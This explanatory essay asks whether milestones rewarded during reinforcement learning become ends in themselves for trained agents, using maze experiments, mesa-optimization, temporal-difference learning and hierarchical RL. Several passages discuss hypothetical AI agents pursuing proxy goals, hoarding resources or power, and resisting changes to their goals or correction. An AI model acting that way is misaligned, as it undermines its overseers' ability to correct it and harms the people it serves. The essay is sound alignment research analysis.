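# Whether subgoals rewarded in training become terminal goals of the trained agent

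## What would it mean for a subgoal to become a terminal goal?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers use this method to train game-playing systems, robots and, more recently, language models that write code or operate a web browser. Many of these tasks give reward only at the end. Learning from so little feedback is slow, so designers often reward steps along the way as well. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, worry that the agent may come to pursue these steps for their own sake, and keep pursuing them when they no longer help complete the task.

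*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the worry with a small maze game containing keys and chests, based on a 2019 suggestion by Matthew Barnett. The agent collects a key by walking over it. If it reaches a chest with at least one key, the chest opens, which uses up one key. Only opening chests earns reward, so collecting a key is a milestone on the way to opening a chest.

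### Reward and value

At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $S_t$ (where it stands, what the maze contains, how many keys it holds) and takes an action $A_t$. The reward function $R$ is the rule that turns the state and action into a number. Say it gives 1 when the action opens a chest and 0 otherwise. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the return, the total that the agent should make as large as possible, as

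$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} R(S_k, A_k)$$

where $T$ is the last step of the episode (one play of the game) and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a chest that the agent opens six steps from now adds $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ to the return.

The policy, $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the systems at issue here it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. The value function gives the return to expect from a state if the agent follows its policy from there on:

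$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Z_t \mid S_t = s]$$

An accurate value function assigns value to holding a key only to the extent that the key leads to a chest, so holding a key can have value even when picking it up earns no reward. Suppose the maze has one chest, and the agent must walk four steps to a key and then six more to the chest. For a policy that goes straight there, the value is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ at the start and $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ once the agent holds the key, although the reward for picking up the key is 0. If someone removes the chest, the value of holding the key drops to 0, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

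### Why designers reward milestones at all

The chest reward is sparse, meaning it comes rarely and only after a whole chain of actions has gone right. Early in training, the policy acts more or less at random. If it finds a key in one episode out of ten, and then a chest in one out of ten of those, 99 episodes in 100 contain no reward to learn from. With four such stages instead of two, only one episode in 10,000 would contain a reward.

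When the agent does succeed, which is rare, it is hard to determine which actions led to the reward. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The agent may have taken two hundred actions before the chest opened, most of them aimless and a few decisive, and the single number at the end does not indicate which were which. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to Marvin Minsky's 1961 work and illustrate it with a toy example in which the agent chooses between two actions in every state, but only the first choice determines whether it gets the reward. A learner that spreads credit evenly over the episode would reinforce many irrelevant actions along with the one that mattered.

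Current language models have this problem, and longer tasks make it worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 56 methods from January 2024 to July 2026 for assigning credit in language-model training. A model solving a mathematics problem produces one long answer, while a model working as an agent may go through 10 to 100 or more rounds of acting and reading the result. In one software-engineering setup cited in the survey, an average attempt took about 64 rounds and 131,000 tokens (fragments of text, roughly a word or less each). Some widely used methods give every token in an attempt the same credit, so a wrong step in round 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it.

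Designers have three usual remedies. They can add a milestone reward, such as 0.2 for each key. They can leave the rewards alone and begin with easier tasks, for instance by placing the agent, already holding a key, next to a chest and moving the starting point back as it improves. Researchers call such a sequence of tasks a curriculum. Or they can reward keys early in training and reduce that reward to zero once the agent opens chests reliably. This last method resembles what animal trainers call shaping. In machine learning, "reward shaping" refers more broadly to adding any reward to the task's own to speed up learning, whether or not the designer later withdraws it.

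Zhang distinguishes reward shaping from credit assignment because shaping adds an extra signal without estimating which actions produced the outcome. The designer bases that signal on a guess that keys lead to success, which can be right in the training mazes but wrong elsewhere.

### Means and ends in a trained network

An agent pursues an instrumental goal because it leads to something else, and a terminal goal for its own sake. People can often report which of their goals are which, though not always accurately. A trained network doesn't come with a list of goals labeled instrumental or terminal, so anyone who claims that a subgoal has become terminal has to explain how the agent would differ if the claim were true.

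The word "goal" can mean two things. *Two Notions of a Goal*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, distinguishes target states, the states of the world that an agent's actions aim at, from success metrics, the quantities that the agent maximizes. According to a later clarification by its author, the metric measures success from the agent's own standpoint, not that of the person trying to align it. For the maze agent, the metric in training is chest reward, while the target states are whatever places and objects the trained policy steers towards. Instrumental and terminal goals are both kinds of target state, so a researcher can know the reward function exactly and still not know whether the policy treats keys as a means or an end.

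The essay also links the distinction between means and ends to planning, and expresses doubt that it applies to simpler learners such as fruit flies. If that is right, then for a small network that maps each screen image straight to a movement, there may be no fact about whether keys are "really" terminal beyond what the network does in various mazes. I think this view is hard to avoid for the simplest agents, but much less attractive for systems that write out plans.

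### Three claims that sound alike

When people say that an agent "came to value the keys", they may mean that the reward function rewards collecting keys, that the agent has learned to pursue keys even though they aren't rewarded, or that the agent merely collects keys out of habit.

If the designer leaves the reward of 0.2 per key in place, an agent that collects every key, needed or not, may simply be doing what earns the most reward. Alignment researchers call this reward misspecification, and the remedy is to change the reward function. The agent's score reveals the problem because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent with a misspecified reward behaves in unintended ways but still scores highly on the reward function.

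An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward function is correct. In Langosco and colleagues' training mazes, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, but there were twice as many chests as keys. The number of keys limited how many chests it could open, so a policy of gathering keys and opening chests along the way earned high reward. This made collecting keys a proxy goal, meaning a goal that requires nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in training but not elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the two goals require different behaviour and the agent remains competent but appears to optimize some other reward $R'$ instead of the intended reward $R$, and scores poorly on $R$.

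An agent might move towards keys out of habit, without pursuing them. The network may have learned to step towards any key in view because this was rewarded in training, and nothing has since changed that response. People similarly flick a light switch out of habit during a power cut, without wanting the switch to be up. Such a habit should be rigid, so it fails when the key is behind an unfamiliar kind of wall, whereas an agent that pursues keys finds a way round.

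Langosco and colleagues give a formal version of this contrast, which they take from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. They compare two explanations of an observed path $\tau$ through the maze. Either an "agent" that optimizes some reward function $R$ produced it, or a "device" $d$, a fixed rule for acting, did:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

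The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward function or device was beforehand. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average. In a simple grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent to a policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 to one that got stuck when the researchers moved its starting point. The method is hard to use beyond such simple cases, because the sums quickly become intractable and nobody has a good way to set the prior weights over goals. It also can't show whether a goal is terminal, since an agent that fetches keys only to open chests is just as goal-directed as one that collects them for their own sake.

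These distinctions are somewhat less clear when the designer later withdraws a shaping reward. If keys earned reward throughout training and stopped earning it only at deployment, continued key-collecting reflects the reward the agent trained on. If the reward stopped long before training ended, and the agent had ample chance to learn that surplus keys earn nothing, continued key-collecting is better evidence of a learned goal or a habit.

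### Making the keys useless

The working criterion is the devaluation test, in which an experimenter makes the means useless and checks whether the agent still pursues it. Psychologists developed the test for animals. For example, they would spoil the food a rat gets for pressing a lever and watch whether the rat still pressed it. In the maze, an experimenter can supply more keys than chests, leave all the chests unlocked, or attach a penalty to each key.

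Even without a penalty, collecting surplus keys takes time. Suppose the agent holds a key and stands six steps from the last chest, and a spare key lies two steps off its path. Fetching the spare adds four steps, which cuts the return by about a third, from 0.53 to 0.35. An agent that collects keys only to open chests, and understands its situation, should leave the spare. Langosco and colleagues' agents went out of their way to collect such keys.

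The experimenter should also hold the policy's weights fixed during the test. Otherwise the new mazes become further training, and if the agent stops seeking keys, that might show only that it has learned something new. It also helps to compare the agent's behavior in mazes where keys are still useful, because an agent that ignores useless keys may just be lost.

However, several explanations fit an agent's continuing to collect surplus keys. It could be pursuing a goal or following a habit. It could also hold a mistaken belief, since another key was worth having in every training maze and the agent may "expect" the same here. Further tests can distinguish these explanations, at least in principle. The table shows what each one predicts in a clean case.

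| Explanation | Score on the training reward function | Keys behind unfamiliar obstacles | Clear evidence that keys open nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward function pays for keys | High | Finds a way to them | Depends on what the agent learned to pursue |
| Learned goal of having keys | Low | Finds a way to them | Continues |
| Habit | Low | Often fails | Continues while the familiar cue is present |
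| Mistaken belief that keys help | Low | Finds a way to them | Stops |

The last column assumes that the agent can use the evidence. The maze agents in *Goal Misgeneralization* were feedforward networks, which keep no memory from one step to the next, so their moves cannot depend on whether the last three keys opened anything. Because no experience during the episode could correct such an agent's "belief" that keys help, that belief may amount to the same thing as a "goal" of having keys. An experimenter can clearly distinguish the two only in agents that can remember what the keys did or be told that keys don't help.

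The test also does not identify exactly which goal the agent is pursuing. An agent that collects keys might be attracted to small objects of a certain colour. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives could explain the behaviour in all their experiments, and they tested two possible objectives in one of them. In CoinRun, a platform game, they trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent still ran to that end. It might have learned to move right, or to seek the end wall. The researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right".

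An agent that skips every spare key could still place a small weight on keys for their own sake, but too small to justify the detour. Varying the length of the detour would help detect this. An experimenter can start with spare keys directly on the path to the chest, which require no detour, and move them outwards a step at a time to find the distance at which the agent stops collecting them.

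## What is the argument that rewarded milestones become ends, and why would it matter?

The agents that went out of their way for spare keys had trained in mazes where Langosco and colleagues kept keys scarce. The general argument concerns ordinary training, where nobody has arranged the tasks to produce a wrong goal. It also concerns subgoals that are useful in many more places than a key is, such as getting money or information. Different people have contributed parts of it. Put together, it goes like this:

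1. Hard tasks reward an agent too rarely for it to learn from the final reward alone, so designers add feedback along the way.
2. Some subgoals, such as gaining resources, information or influence, help in a large share of the training tasks.
3. Training strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward, and the agent's reasons for the behaviour don't enter the calculation.
4. In the training tasks, an agent that wants the subgoal for its own sake earns about as much reward as one that wants it only as a means.
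5. Nothing else about training reliably favours the agent that wants it only as a means.

So training may produce an agent that wants the subgoal for its own sake and would keep pursuing it after it stopped being useful. The conclusion requires premises 4 and 5, which are easy to leave out.

People often explain the idea by analogy with money. In *Subgoal Stomp*, a LessWrong wiki entry, someone sets out to get rich in order to live better and, after years of hard work, comes to value money for its own sake. The entry credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the term "subgoal stomp", though not with the money example. He used the term in *Creating Friendly AI* for a subgoal that replaces the goal it was meant to serve.

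Unlike the workaholic, who used to want a better life and lost sight of it, an agent that starts from random weights has no earlier goal to lose. It may want keys from early on and never want open chests. According to the same wiki entry, a sufficiently intelligent AI won't allow its goals to change, because a change would make its present goals less likely to be achieved. If so, an agent with enough control over its own training might keep its original goal where the workaholic didn't. But an agent that wanted the wrong thing from the start would have the same reason to resist correction.

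### Training selects on results

Evan Hubinger and co-authors gave premise 3 a formal statement in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They consider a trained network that itself searches for actions that score well on some objective, and they call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its own objective is $O_{\text{mesa}}$. The objective that training uses, for example expected return, is $O_{\text{base}}$. If the network acts optimally by its own standard, training looks for the weights

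$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

The right-hand expression describes how the network's own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$, determines its policy. The left-hand expression describes how training ranks the policies, and it depends on $O_{\text{mesa}}$ only through the resulting behaviour. Two networks with different objectives but the same behaviour in training therefore get the same score.

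Hubinger and co-authors illustrate this with a lamp that comes on ten seconds after someone presses a button, and never otherwise. If reward depends only on the lamp, an agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants light will both press as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light and not with the press, so it must be for the light. But selecting agents by their behaviour can't use this timing to tell the two apart, since they behave identically.

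Pressing the button is a milestone, and a designer in a hurry might well reward it. Some of the reward would then arrive when the agent presses the button, and anyone who saw only the record of rewards would wrongly conclude that pressing it was worth something in itself.

The paper uses "proxy alignment" for agents that do well in training by pursuing something related to the base objective. Two simple cases have names that can mislead. In "side-effect alignment", pursuing the agent's own goal also advances the base objective. A cleaning robot that wants to sweep dusty floors leaves them clean, although it would scatter the dust and sweep again if it could. In "instrumental alignment", the agent pursues the base objective as a means to its own goal. A robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor to get it, but will vacuum up the soil in a potted plant if that is quicker.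 An agent that wants keys and opens chests that happen to be in its way resembles the sweeping robot, because what it wants comes causally before the reward. An agent that wanted to hear chests creak open would resemble the vacuuming robot.

### How equal are the rewards?

Premise 4's claim that both agents earn about the same holds only under certain conditions. In the earlier maze with one key and one chest, only the chest earns reward. An agent that wants only keys has no reason to go on once it has the key, so its return is 0 and training will select against it. An agent that wants both keys and open chests gets 0.35, the same as one that wants only open chests. So in a maze like this, an agent that wants the milestone could survive training only if it also wants the intended goal. In other mazes, an agent that wants only the milestone can survive if pursuing it also brings in the final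 reward, as when chests lie along the route between keys.

The returns are no longer equal when a maze contains spare keys. In the earlier example, fetching a spare key two steps off the path cut the return from 0.53 to 0.35. If one training episode in a hundred has such a maze, and the other episodes also offer 0.53, the agent's tendency to fetch spare keys lowers its average return by less than 0.002 per episode, or about a third of one per cent. Training therefore discourages the tendency, but only weakly.

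Perhaps even weak training pressure can change an agent's goals if it lasts. The 2025 essay *What goals will AIs have?* presents an argument for this about a hypothetical future system trained on a wide variety of tasks. An agent that pursues anything other than reward will sometimes earn less than it could, and each time this happens training will change it a little, so a capable agent that understands its situation should end up trying to get rewarded. That would replace the attachment to milestones with another unintended goal. The essay also lists objections: training has a finite number of steps, conflicts between the agent's goal and reward may be rare or absent, and some other goal that fits the training tasks perfectly may be easier to learn. The outcome depends on how often the conflicts occur and how strongly the network responds to them, neither of which can be worked out from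 the premises.

### Useful in training, or useful for almost anything

Keys help in a single maze game, so to support a worry about resources and influence, the argument needs premise 2, that some subgoals help across many training tasks. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022, revised March 2025), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann start from the rule of thumb that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. They accept that training on a wider range of tasks removes many accidental correlations. For example, if only one task in a thousand has keys, wanting keys explains very little of the reward.

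They are concerned about correlations that persist even when training tasks vary. Many real-world tasks require the agent to acquire resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce that goal. They compare this to people evolving a desire for social approval because it correlated with genetic fitness. On this view, varied training helps prevent an agent from becoming attached to a particular milestone, but is much less protective when the same kind of milestone recurs across tasks.

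It isn't obvious that a network would learn such a general goal. "Resources" might mean keys in a maze, gold in a strategy game and memory on a server, and an agent could learn to pursue each separately. To want resources in general, it would have to represent what these things have in common and base its goal on that. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview, Ngo gives a reason to take the possibility seriously. He regards abstraction, the ability to see a higher-level pattern, as central to intelligence. Developers want systems to generalize this way about how the world works but not about their goals, and he thinks it is hard to get the first without the second.

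*What goals will AIs have?* gives three examples of generally useful subgoals that an AI might hold as terminal goals: a curiosity drive, a drive to accumulate resources, and something like boredom, which would help an agent escape repetitive situations. It also notes the objection that these goals are rather specific compared with all the other proxies a system could learn. Three people involved in the essay put the probability that proxies or generally useful subgoals would feature prominently in the hypothetical system's behaviour at 50%, 80% and 50%. These probabilities are high, but they cover a broad category that includes proxies with no general use, so they shouldn't count as estimates for the argument about resources.

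Resources also appear in a better-known argument that is easy to confuse with this one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 instrumental convergence thesis holds that some subgoals are useful for achieving almost any final goal. As Ngo and colleagues recount, Alexander Turner and others later formalized the thesis by defining the power of a state as its average value over a wide range of reward functions. Turner and others proved that in many environments the best policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move towards high-power states.

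For example, suppose an agent stands at a fork, with one room down the left corridor and three down the right, and can visit only one room. If a reward function assigns each room a reward at random, the best room will be on the right three times out of four. Turning right is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though the best room differs among them.

None of these agents wants the right-hand corridor for its own sake, and the agents in other instrumental convergence arguments don't want their subgoals for their own sake either. *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows Dmitri Gallow in separating the thesis that power is a useful subgoal for a relevant range of goals from the thesis that superintelligent agents will in fact pursue such subgoals. Both could be true of an agent that values power only as a means and would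 stop pursuing it once it no longer helped.

A subgoal that is useful across the training tasks may not be useful for most final goals, and vice versa. Keys are useful throughout the maze game but for hardly anything outside it. Avoiding being switched off would help with nearly any goal, but training never rewards it if no training task involves that danger. Resources are useful both in training and for most final goals, so it is hard to tell why an agent seeks them. It may have worked out that they would help, or it may want them because training has so often rewarded getting them. In the AXRP interview, Ngo says an AI might seek power to achieve some other goal or "just for the sake of it", as some people do.

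### How much depends on the milestone reward?

Only premise 1 involves feedback along the way, and the others can hold without it. The agents in Langosco and colleagues' mazes never received a reward for picking up a key, but they learned to pursue keys because keys regularly came before chests.

A milestone reward can still make the outcome more likely. In 100 episodes, the untrained agent described earlier finds about ten keys and opens one chest. With a reward of 0.2 per key and 1 per chest, the keys bring in 2 and the chest brings in 1 (ignoring the discount), so two thirds of the reward the agent learns from at this stage comes from keys. In the one-chest maze, the milestone reward also raises the return of an agent whose only goal is keys from 0 to $0.2 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.13$. That is well below the 0.48 available to an agent that goes on to the chest, but few agents get that far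 early in training.

A curriculum might have a similar effect without any extra reward if its early stages consist mostly of reaching the milestone. *What goals will AIs have?* gives a speculative example in which an AI first trains on thousands of computer games, many of which display a score, and only later learns office work. It might still want to make such numbers go up. If someone then added a shiny score counter to its workplace chat program, the counter would somewhat distract the AI from its job.

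So the claim that agents come to want useful subgoals for their own sake needs to be tested separately from the claim that rewarding those subgoals makes this more common. Langosco and colleagues' result bears on the first claim but can't support the second, because the study had no agents rewarded for keys to compare with the others.

If milestone rewards cause subgoals to become terminal goals, designers can withdraw those rewards or design them so that they don't change which policy is best. If a subgoal can become terminal just because it is regularly useful, changing the reward won't help much, and designers would instead have to include training tasks in which the subgoal is useless or harmful.

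### What changes when a means becomes an end

Whether rewarded milestones become ends also affects how far a modest task limits a powerful agent. Ngo and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", meaning that even an agent that only wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stay in operation. They point out that this reason lasts only until the coffee arrives. In their account, subgoals become large and long-lasting when the final goal is broad in scope, that is, when it covers long periods, large scales or many kinds of task. This suggests that giving agents small goals could limit the danger. That would fail for an agent that wanted resources for their own sake, because finishing the task would give it no reason to stop collecting them. Such an agent would also seek resources without having a grand plan that required them.

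John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2025 that the two kinds of goal also differ in how an agent pursues them. An agent pursuing an instrumental goal has to avoid disrupting the other parts of the plan that the goal serves. A terminal goal has no such limit. Suppose the maze has a wooden bridge on the way to the chest, and burning the bridge would get the agent its key sooner. An agent that wants the key in order to open the chest will leave the bridge alone, even if nobody has told it to, because it needs the bridge to reach the chest. An agent that wants only the key has no reason to spare the bridge. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, an agent that starts to treat a means as an end loses this restraint, even if it pursues that goal no harder than before.

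An agent that treats resources purely as a means can still be dangerous, because this restraint protects only what the agent's own plan requires. Once the agent has crossed the bridge for the last time, it has no reason to preserve the bridge for anyone else. And if its final goal is broad enough, its plan may require so many resources that very little is left for other people, even if each part of the plan avoids interfering with the others.

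Terminal goals need not be unlimited. An agent that wants to own one key is satisfied when it has one. An agent that wants both keys and open chests would also spare the bridge if it cared enough about the chest. Ngo and colleagues think a policy could learn several goals like this, some intended and some not, which interact in complicated ways. They don't find this very reassuring, because an agent that strongly pursues an unintended goal will look for ways around the limits set by its better goals, and a more capable agent will find more of them. How much it matters that a subgoal has become terminal therefore depends on how much of the thing the agent wants and what else it cares about.

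### Which premises are open to test

The premise that the agent's reasons don't enter the calculation follows from how standard training methods work. Hubinger and co-authors note that, as a partial exception, some methods also select on a network's internal structure, for instance by penalizing large weights, but so coarsely that they hardly distinguish one goal from another. The other premises are at least partly empirical.

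| Premise | Does it need milestone rewards? | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hard tasks need feedback along the way | It is the reason for having them | Whether agents can learn the same tasks from the final reward alone |
| 2. Some subgoals help in many training tasks | No | How often the subgoal comes before reward across a real set of tasks |
| 3. The agent's reasons don't enter the calculation | No | Mostly settled by how the training method works |
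| 4. Both kinds of agent earn about the same | No, but they improve the returns of agents that want the milestone | How often training includes cases where the subgoal is useless, and what pursuing it costs there |
| 5. Nothing else favours the agent that wants it only as a means | No | Devaluation tests on trained agents |

A devaluation test is evidence about premise 5 only if the agent could have learned during training that the subgoal can be useless. The most informative experiments would therefore vary how often the subgoal is useless in training, and train some agents with a milestone reward and others without one.

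Even that would not be enough to support the concern about resources in general. Experimenters would have to train an agent on tasks that require several different resources, then offer it a new one that it has never needed and that doesn't help with its task. If the agent hoarded the new resource despite having evidence that the resource was useless, that would support the argument much better than any number of agents that collect too many keys.

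## Why would training store a means as an end?

Training may fail to remove an agent that wants keys for their own sake if that agent earns about as much reward as one that wants them only to open the chest. Such an agent would arise in the first place partly because working out what a key is worth takes computation, so learning algorithms store the result and reuse it, usually without storing the reason.

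### How value spreads from the chest to the key

Many reinforcement learning systems learn their value function by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimate for each state using the estimate for the state that follows it. Suppose the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$. If $V$ is its current estimate of the value function, the temporal-difference error is

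$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The first two terms are a fresh estimate of what $s$ is worth, made one step later and with slightly more information. The algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way towards it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far.

Suppose an agent walks to a key and then to a chest by the same route in every episode. All its estimates start at 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. In the first episode, every error is 0 until the agent opens the chest. Opening it earns a reward of 1, so the estimate for standing next to the chest with a key rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the agent steps into that state from the square before it. The error for this step is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, so the estimate for the earlier square rises to 0.225.

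| Episode | Next to the chest | One step away | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Eventually | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Value moves back one step per episode. If the key is six steps from the chest, the state reached by picking it up first gets a positive estimate in the seventh episode. The starting square, four steps earlier, gets one in the eleventh. The estimates eventually settle at 0.53 and 0.35, the values calculated earlier for this maze, although the agent has never received a reward for picking up a key. Many modern algorithms pass errors back over several steps at once, which is faster but leads to much the same values.

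Once the key has a stored value, finding one affects learning much as a reward would. Suppose the agent is in a state with an estimated value of 0.1 and steps onto a key, which takes it to a state with an estimated value of 0.53. The error is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.53 - 0.1 \approx 0.38$. Actor-critic methods, which train a policy alongside a value function, also use this error to adjust the policy. A positive error makes the action more likely, so the agent's tendency to step onto keys grows as much as if its estimates had been 0 and the step had earned a reward of 0.38.

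The stored value of 0.53 could come from a chest six steps away, or from the key being worth 0.53 in itself, with no later reward. An agent that chooses by comparing stored values would behave the same way in either case, so in this limited sense ordinary value learning already stores a means as if it were an end.

The difference appears when the means becomes useless. Suppose the agent is next to the chest with a key, in a state with a stored value of 1, and someone empties the chest without changing how it looks. The agent opens it, receives nothing, and the episode ends, so the error is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$ and the stored value falls to 0.5. It falls to 0.25 after a second empty chest and below 0.001 after ten. If the network is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change, the stored value stays at 1 however many empty chests the agent opens.

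Even a network that keeps learning corrects the value of the key more slowly than the value of standing next to the chest. With one-step updates, the lower estimates spread back along the route gradually, just as the higher ones did. If the agent keeps making the same trip, the value of picking up the key doesn't start to fall until the seventh episode after someone empties the chest.

Stored values don't always lead an agent to hoard keys. The network estimates the value of a whole state, including how many keys the agent holds and what the chests look like. If the training mazes had included visibly empty chests, the network could have learned that keys are worth nothing there, and the agent would then leave them alone even with the network's weights frozen. The risk is in states that training didn't cover, where the estimate depends on which familiar states they resemble.

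Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of future AI systems, develops this point in *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026). Any history of rewards fits many value functions, which assign the same values to everything the agent has experienced but different values to new situations. For example, if the designer penalizes an agent when it lies and gets caught, the agent may learn to assign a low value to lying or to getting caught. Byrnes adds that an intelligent agent keeps thinking of new plans, and that its value function is most likely to be wrong about those plans.

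He also describes how credit can go to the wrong thing. If Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her twin, Jessa, the victim becomes wary of Jessa. More generally, value can only attach to concepts the agent already has, and early in training it has very few. This could matter for milestones. The untrained maze agent picks up about ten keys for every chest it opens, so it may well learn to recognize keys first. If so, value would most naturally attach to keys.

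### What reward strengthens

Many trained agents don't consult a value function when they act. In policy-gradient methods, reward changes the policy's own weights, and engineers often discard the value function once training ends. REINFORCE, one of the simplest of these methods, changes the weights $\theta$ after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, Z_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

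where $Z_t$ is the return that followed. In words, the update makes the action more likely in that state, by an amount that depends on how much reward came afterwards. After a successful episode, stepping onto the key and stepping up to the chest both become more likely. The formula has no term for why the agent took either step.

Alexander Turner built a general view of reward on this kind of observation in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He thinks reward is better described as what shapes the agent, or "chisels cognitive grooves" into it, than as what the agent is trying to get, which is how people often describe it. Suppose a person trains an AI by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen whatever leads to trash in the can, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. The AI may later come to understand what the button does, but it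 has not earned reward by acting to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no particular reason to expect it to seize the button.

Turner has since narrowed the essay's claims. He originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim about policy-gradient methods and said only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy gradients, in which the agent learns without building an explicit model of its environment.

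We can't predict what an agent will come to pursue just by working out what it was "trying" to do when the reward arrived. Early in training, an agent in a maze steps onto a key by accident, so there is no key-seeking computation for the reward to strengthen. The update changes whichever weights most readily make that step more likely. The agent could learn to respond to keys, or to the shape of the corridor where the key was.

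A designer who gives a milestone reward of 0.2 for each key usually wants the agent to find more keys while it is learning, and doesn't mean that a key is worth a fifth of a chest. Turner names reward shaping as the most prominent exception to the habit of treating rewards as statements of what matters. But the designer's intent doesn't change how the update works. In the first 100 episodes, the agent picks up a key and fails to open a chest about nine times. These episodes produce no learning under REINFORCE unless there is a milestone reward, in which case each one makes key-fetching more likely without affecting what the agent does with the key.

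Turner also argues that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it, as pressing the button did in the lamp example. He therefore expects an agent to start pursuing something that regularly accompanies reward before it could come to pursue reward itself. Milestones are good candidates because the agent meets them early and often, although including keys that open nothing makes it possible to some extent for training to distinguish milestones from reward.

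Generally useful subgoals look more worrying than keys because of a qualification in the essay. Turner notes that when an agent trains on a broad range of tasks, many of those tasks may strengthen thinking about reward, while anything specific to one task is strengthened only in that context. He raises this as one way an agent might come to care about reward. The same reasoning would apply to resources if the network represents them as one kind of thing.

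The essay reports no experiments, and Turner says he holds parts of his model weakly. The essay also conflicts with the argument in *What goals will AIs have?* that persistent training pressure would eventually produce a reward-seeker. Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer" suggests a test in which the agent chooses between reward without the task and the task without reward. To test whether the agent values a milestone for its own sake, an experimenter could add a third option, in which the agent reaches the milestone but neither completes the task nor earns reward.

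### Subgoals as whole objectives

A network trained on the whole task may or may not end up treating keys as an end. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, designers deliberately create something like this. They split a task into subtasks and train a separate policy for each, so one policy might be trained only to get a key. A higher-level policy selects which of them to run.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) precisely describes the harm that storing a means as an end can do. In MAXQ, the programmer specifies when each subtask ends and can attach a pseudo-reward to the states in which it might end. The agent then learns a policy for that subtask that maximizes the ordinary reward collected along the way plus the pseudo-reward at the end.

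A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if no other policy that fits the hierarchy earns more reward on the whole task. It is *recursively optimal* if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask alone, given the policies of the subtasks below it. MAXQ converges to a recursively optimal policy, which can earn less reward on the whole task than a hierarchically optimal one.

Dietterich illustrates the gap with a robot that starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. Each move gives a reward of −1. Two doors connect the rooms, and the programmer defines a subtask, Exit, that ends when the robot goes through either one. The goal is two moves from the far side of the upper door and six from the far side of the lower door. With a pseudo-reward of 0 for both exits, the robot learns a policy for Exit that takes whichever door is nearer to the robot.

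Suppose the robot needs two moves to get through the lower door and four to get through the upper one. The policy for Exit picks the lower door because that finishes its subtask in fewer moves. The robot then needs six more moves to complete the trip, for a total of eight. Going through the upper door would have taken six in total. The robot takes a third longer than it needs to, even though each part of the policy does its own job perfectly.

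Dietterich points out that the programmer can fix this by setting the pseudo-rewards to $-2$ for the upper door and $-6$ for the lower one. The upper door then totals $-4 - 2 = -6$ and the lower door $-2 - 6 = -8$, so the policy for Exit chooses the upper door. The loss disappears if the reward for reaching a milestone equals the true value of being there. (Potential-based shaping also relies on scores assigned to states, but uses the differences between them.) But the programmer would have to know the true values in advance, and learning them is much of what makes the task hard. An earlier method by Dean and Lin starts with guesses and improves them by solving the task repeatedly, which isn't always faster than solving it once without subtasks.

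Badly chosen subgoals can also prevent the robot from ever finishing. Suppose it can also move west, and the programmer makes the natural choice of ending the right-hand room's subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most of the room, a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot moves back and forth between the two rooms forever, completing a subtask each time it leaves one.

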